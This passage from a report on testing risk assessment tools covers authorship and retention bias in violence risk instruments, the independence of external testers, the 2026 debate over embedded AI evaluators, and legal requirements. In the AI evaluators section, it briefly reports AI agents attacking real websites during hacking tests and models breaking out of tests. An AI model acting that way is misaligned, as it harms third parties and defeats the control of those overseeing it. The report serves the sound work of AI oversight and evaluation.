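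| Main difficulty | Unmodelled scenarios can make the total too low | Large networks need a great many probabilities |

The approaches suit different decisions. A company choosing between safeguards needs to know which step of an attack each one would block, while a regulator deciding whether to halt a release needs the probability of crossing a limit. People who developed each approach helped write the paper, so its comparison is not independent.

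Neither approach has been validated against outcomes. The catastrophes in question have not happened, and there are few good records of near misses. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest checking parts of a risk model. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI model helps novices with a hacking task and compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step. They could also vary each input to see where an error would change the answer most, though this would not show whether there is an error.

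The steps in these models also depend on one another. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, yet most current models treat such abilities as independent. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and argue that people should be more confident when the results agree. That is reasonable if the models also use different evidence, but models that all rely on the same few experts can share the same mistake.

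### Can an instrument be useful without predicting harm?

An instrument may be worth using even if its scores predict nothing, because the questions prompt people to look for problems and the answers record their reasons. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly that risk models can expose hidden assumptions and missing evidence before anyone adds numbers. One *RiskLens* participant said that reading about real incidents made it easier to justify ratings that began as "a gut feeling". Some officials in the Australian pilot said the assessment had led them to change their projects.

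This evidence comes from users' own accounts, and a randomised trial would be more convincing. The city could give 40 teams the same description of a housing tool with ten planted faults. Half would complete the form, and the others would spend the same time on their usual review. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would count the faults it found and the useful changes it proposed. They should also check whether teams stopped looking once they reached a Low rating.

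To test whether the form works as a record, the city could give completed copies to officials who had not worked on the project and ask them to explain why the team accepted each risk. If they explained this more accurately than officials who had only the usual project file, the form would be useful as a record even if its scores predicted harm poorly.

That value would not justify using the score to decide which projects avoid scrutiny, as the Canadian and Australian tools do, unless projects with the lowest rating are less likely to cause serious harm. An agency without evidence of that could keep the questions and written reasons but choose projects for review another way, and include a random sample of those that look safe.

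## Does it matter who the testers are and who controls the test?

Who runs a test can change its result. The best evidence comes from tools that predict violence by offenders and psychiatric patients. Designers of these tools have reported much more accurate predictions from them than other researchers have, and in one experiment experts scored the same offenders differently depending on which side they thought had hired them. Nobody seems to have made either comparison with an AI risk assessment tool.

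### Designers' studies and independent studies

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, reviewed 83 studies of nine widely used tools. The studies covered 104 samples totaling 30,165 people, 31% of whom offended over an average of four and a half years. For 12 of the samples, the researchers included a designer of the tool.

The review compares these samples with the other 92 using the diagnostic odds ratio. The ratio is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1.

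| Diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Designer among the authors | No designer among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 6.22 (4.68 to 8.26) | 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) |
| All tools, counting translators as designers | 4.45 (3.06 to 6.47) | 3.04 (2.36 to 3.91) |
| Tools that use a formula | 5.38 (3.82 to 7.58) | 2.56 (1.98 to 3.30) |
| Tools that guide professional judgement | 8.60 (5.15 to 14.35) | 5.07 (3.27 to 7.84) |

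If a tool flags half of the people who never offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it would flag 86% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means it would flag 75%.

But the doubling depends on how the reviewers analysed the data. The figures in the table count anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. When Singh and colleagues counted only high ratings, they found no clear difference between designers and others. They also tried treating translators as designers, because translators often have a stake in a tool in their own country. This narrowed the gap, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

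The mix of tools may matter too. Three of the nine tools were never tested by their designers, and those three account for 37 of the 92 independent samples. One of them, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, began as a measure of personality, so it might well predict offending less accurately than a tool built to predict it. Designers had tested each of the other six tools in at most three studies, too few for Singh and colleagues to compare designers with outsiders on the same tool.

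Designers might get better results because they leave disappointing studies unpublished or make choices in the analysis that favour their tool. The rival explanation is fidelity, meaning that designers know the manual, train their assessors properly and use the tool on the kind of people it was made for. Their studies would then show how well the tool works when it is used as intended.

The review can't show which explanation is right. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between assessors accounted for the gap, but only 37 samples were reported to have trained assessors. Agreement was acceptable in all 56 samples where researchers had checked it, so it varied too little to explain much. When Singh and colleagues allowed for the type of offence and the samples' age and ethnic make-up together, the evidence for an authorship effect became borderline (p = 0.08). They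 also report that the effect was specific to journal articles, but designers contributed only two unpublished samples, so that comparison provides almost no evidence about whether designers were hiding bad results.

According to Singh and colleagues, earlier reviews disagreed about whether tools perform better in studies by their own designers. In 2008 Blair and colleagues found, across three tools, a higher correlation between scores and later offending in designers' studies (0.37) than in independent ones (0.28). The designers of two of those tools replied in 2010 with an analysis that added unpublished studies and removed overlapping samples, and they found similar results in both groups. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found no difference. Both sides may be right, but tool designers, who had the most to lose from a difference, wrote or supervised the analyses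 that found none.

Later work has not resolved the question. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed such tools because the extent and quality of the evidence were still uncertain a decade later. Readers of the older studies often could not account for authorship. Singh and colleagues found 25 studies with a tool's designer or translator among the authors, and none disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

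Even if fidelity explains the whole gap, the designers' figure applies only to agencies that can match the designers' training and cases. Other agencies choosing a tool should expect results closer to the independent figure.

For many AI instruments, the only agreement figure comes from insiders. VERA-MH's comes from its developer's clinicians, and SSVC's comes mostly from the system's authors. But authors don't always benefit from high agreement. Jafari and colleagues argued that experts hold different principles, and low agreement supported that argument.

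### Experts who thought they were working for one side

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk tools. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those in the prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, and the largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. The gaps were generally wider on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which calls for more judgement, than on the other tool, which mostly records facts from the file.

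A gap of that size could easily move a tool into a different severity band. If officials' totals on the city's housing form had a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap would be about 2.5 points. An official working for the tenants might give a tool 14 (High) where one working for the supplier gave it 11 or 12 (Medium).

Records from real cases can't show why experts side with their clients, because a lawyer may have hired an expert who already favored the client's side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes this point about most earlier studies. In their experiment, Murrie and colleagues assigned each expert to a side, so lawyers' choice of experts can't explain the result.

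*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired by one side makes experts feel part of a team, and that they may then, without noticing, give more weight to evidence that fits the team's position. Good intentions are therefore a weak safeguard. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic experts recommend willpower and introspection as cures for bias, and they see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

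The city could repeat the experiment with its own form. It could give 40 officials the same file, tell half of them that the supplier had asked for the assessment and the other half that a tenants' group had, and explain the deception afterwards. Items that the two groups answered very differently would need tighter anchors. In an ordinary reliability test, the city can avoid the problem by not telling assessors who commissioned the work.

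### Five choices that decide independence

Testers described as "external" can have more or less freedom, depending on who selects and pays them, what they may see, whether they may publish, what the instrument's owner may change in their report, and who decides on revisions afterwards. The table shows the usual arrangements for three kinds of test.

| | Owner runs the test | Owner commissions outsiders | Outsiders test without the owner's consent |
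|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | Owner | Owner, unless a third party does it | Testers and their funders |
| What testers see | Everything, including past assessments | What the contract allows | Published material |
| Decision to publish | Owner | Set by the contract | Testers |
| Changes to the report | Owner can make any change | Set by the contract | Owner can only reply |
| Revision of the instrument | Owner | Owner | Owner, though testers can propose their own version |

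The DTA ran the pilot of its own tool, wrote the report and chose the changes. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work that it arranges. One of them, "methodology reviews", covers how the company evaluates and interprets risk, which is close to a commissioned test of an instrument. The other two mostly test the model. Wunder and colleagues didn't need permission to survey CVSS users, because anyone can read and use CVSS.

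A tool's owner knows what each item is for and has its past assessments, but has less reason than an outsider to look for embarrassing faults. Uninvited testers can publish what they like, but they may choose cases the tool was never meant for, and they rarely get item scores from real use. A commissioned test can combine the strengths of both if the contract is good.

Suppose the city hires a university team to test its housing form. The regional auditor, not the housing department, chooses the team, and the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The team posts its plan before scoring begins and promises to publish whatever it finds. The department then has two weeks to review the draft report and can have mistakes corrected, such as the use of last year's form. It can't remove a low agreement figure or delay the report until it has a better one, but the team prints any objection beside the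 finding. The report should also include the spread of scores, which the AI Safety Index doesn't publish for its own expert panel.

An owner who controls revisions can undo a good test by deleting the items that did badly, yet this control gets less attention than access or payment. The city could require the department to respond publicly to every finding, saying whether it accepts the finding and what it will change. CERT/CC's notes on its revisions to SSVC come close to this. The city could also have the original testers choose the cases for the retest, so that the department can't pick easy ones.

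### The debate over AI evaluators in autumn 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to evaluations by independent third parties, according to a CalMatters story that Lost Coast Outpost republished as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). The debate that followed was mostly about tests of AI systems, but several of its arguments also apply to tests of risk assessment tools.

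More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they wanted from such evaluations in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside the company. The signatories include Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who sit on the AI Safety Index's panel, and the head of SaferAI. The letter has five conditions:

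- Companies should use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment contingent on the findings.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and privacy.
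- Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators should get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Under these conditions, the evaluated company can pay for the test as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The evaluator's chances of future work can still depend on the result, however. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted being careful "because we want them to let us back in". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, because safety claims currently rest on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies choose.

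Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluation, which the letter offers as an example. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses evaluators who recently left an AI company or have a job offer from one. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it doesn't address the pressure on evaluators who want to be invited back. This last problem is the hardest to fix with disclosure, since it affects every evaluator who hopes to continue.

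Access was the other main subject. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting that their models had broken out of tests, but says outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late, because some dangers arise while a company is still developing the model and using it internally. Apollo is moving into embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

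OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

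Even with complete access, evaluators would need a sound way to interpret what they see. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that many questions surrounded the state of the science and the field's independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the strongest version of this argument, saying that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could check.

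Cotra's objection applies directly to risk assessment tools. An evaluator who works inside the company and can access every system still has to judge the risk from the evidence. If two evaluators would judge the same evidence differently, giving them both more evidence may not help, so someone needs to test the method as well as the model.

The arguments about money also apply here, as the experiment by Murrie and colleagues would suggest, but the demand for privileged access mostly doesn't. To test whether people agree when they use a form, researchers need the form, its guidance and a set of case files, and they can write the case files themselves. They need the owner's help mainly for past assessments and records of later harm.

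A tool's owner can prevent outside testing by keeping the tool secret. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the US government uses an unpublished framework to decide which frontier models companies may release. A campaign group sued for the details and received 132 pages of records, which Marcus says revealed very little. Without access to the framework, outsiders can't test whether two officials using it would reach the same decision.

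### The case against outsiders

Outsiders may lack context, so they can misread a technical term or use an instrument on cases it doesn't suit, and then blame the instrument. For example, inexperienced users of the extremism guidelines did worse on the case of Mr G. But if the intended users are also newcomers, the test should measure such mistakes. The owner can prevent unfair tests by stating in advance who should use the instrument, with what training and on which cases.

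Cost is a serious obstacle to testing AI systems. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator says a realistic hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testing a form is far cheaper. The 120-score study of the city's housing form would mainly require officials' time and the work of preparing files and analysing the scores, though a study of whether scores predict harm would cost much more.

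Confidentiality limits what owners can share. Opening AI systems to outsiders can expose trade secrets and private data, and can lead to legal claims against the researchers, according to NTIA, a US government agency. For a risk assessment tool, the sensitive material is usually the completed assessments, which may describe a system's weaknesses. Researchers can often remove names or write realistic substitute cases, though these may omit the details that make real cases hard to score.

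Testers also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside evaluation do too little to protect evaluators' privacy. If an instrument's owner sees the test files in advance, they could tailor the guidance to those files. Testers should therefore keep the files private until scoring ends, then publish whatever they can.

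The most damaging objection is that testing can become a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. One expert in the Carnegie Mellon study doubted that companies would submit to outside assurance at all.

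The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how companies respond to evaluations, which is the right kind of evidence here. Owners of risk assessment tools should face the same scrutiny. If a test finds that assessors can't agree on an item and the next version keeps the same wording without explanation, the test has had no useful effect.

None of these objections is a good reason to leave testing to the tools' owners. Brundage (2026), in a paper on auditing AI companies, argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Those areas also involve trade secrets and specialist knowledge. Brundage leads an institute that promotes AI auditing, but readers don't have to trust Brundage to accept the comparison.

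### What the law requires of the method itself

Current rules focus mostly on who evaluates an AI system and what those evaluators may see, and much less on whether the method of rating risk works.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to an auditing institute cited in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The code's safety and security chapter also expects model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but this covers tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. The code doesn't appear to require a study of whether different people would give the same risk rating to the same test results.

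The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft EU rule that would give the Commission, for its own evaluations, access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and every level of access that employees have. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code requires companies to keep a model's documentation for at least ten years after release. Someone could use that documentation to test a risk rating against later harm, but the code only recommends making it public.

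Illinois passed a law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to MINT Research, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028. A company could pass such an audit by faithfully applying a scoring form that rates dangerous models Low. According to CalMatters, California's new laws create a registry of evaluators and set standards for organisations that verify AI systems, so they too focus on the assessor.

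Standards may not fill the gap soon. NIST has outlined a first draft of a standard on AI testing and validation, but expects it to offer a general framework without prescribing methods, because the field is changing so quickly. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the EU, Japan and the United States. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that governments needn't wait for new laws, because US rules on measuring performance, using evidence in policy and buying goods and services already authorize agencies to demand more rigorous evaluation.

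A city could use that kind of authority when it buys a risk assessment form. Its contract could require the seller to provide an agreement study by people who did not write the form, scores for each item, and a new study after any major revision. US agencies took a comparable approach to hiring tests in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If a test screened out one racial group or sex at a much higher rate, the employer generally had to show that it was valid for the job. None of the AI rules above appears to require similar proof from the owner of a risk instrument.
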